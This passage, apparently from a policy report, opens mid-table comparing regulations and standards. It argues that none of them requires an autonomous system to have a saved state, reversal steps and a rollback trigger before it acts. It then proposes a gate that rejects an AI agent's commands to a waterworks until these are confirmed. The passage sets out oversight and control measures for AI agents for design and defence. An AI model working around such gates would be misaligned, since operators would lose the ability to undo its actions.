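| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers and users of high-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No earlier state; a stop must lead to a safe state | No specific test of a rollback | No, because a person decides |
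| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and guidance on AI agents | Nobody | Nothing compulsory | No | No |

None of these texts requires an autonomous system to have a saved state, steps for reversing its action and a rollback trigger all in place before it acts. UN Regulation 156 comes closest, because a vehicle may not begin an update without enough power to recover if the update fails. But the regulation applies only to updates, and it lets the manufacturer put the vehicle in a safe state instead of restoring the old version.

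The other rules cover parts of the requirement. CM-2(3) covers the captured state, and Article 17 of the EU's financial rules covers the reverse steps and the people who carry them out, but neither covers a trigger. Functional safety standards call for automatic action, but that action moves the system to a safe state without undoing the bad change. For network equipment, the confirmed commit in RFC 6241 combines all three parts, but the standard describes how the feature works without requiring operators to use it.

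An operator that wants to impose the whole requirement on an AI agent therefore has to write it into its own rules or contracts. A short rule could require the gate in front of the waterworks to reject any command from the agent unless it has confirmed the saved settings, tested the account that would restore them and started the timer.
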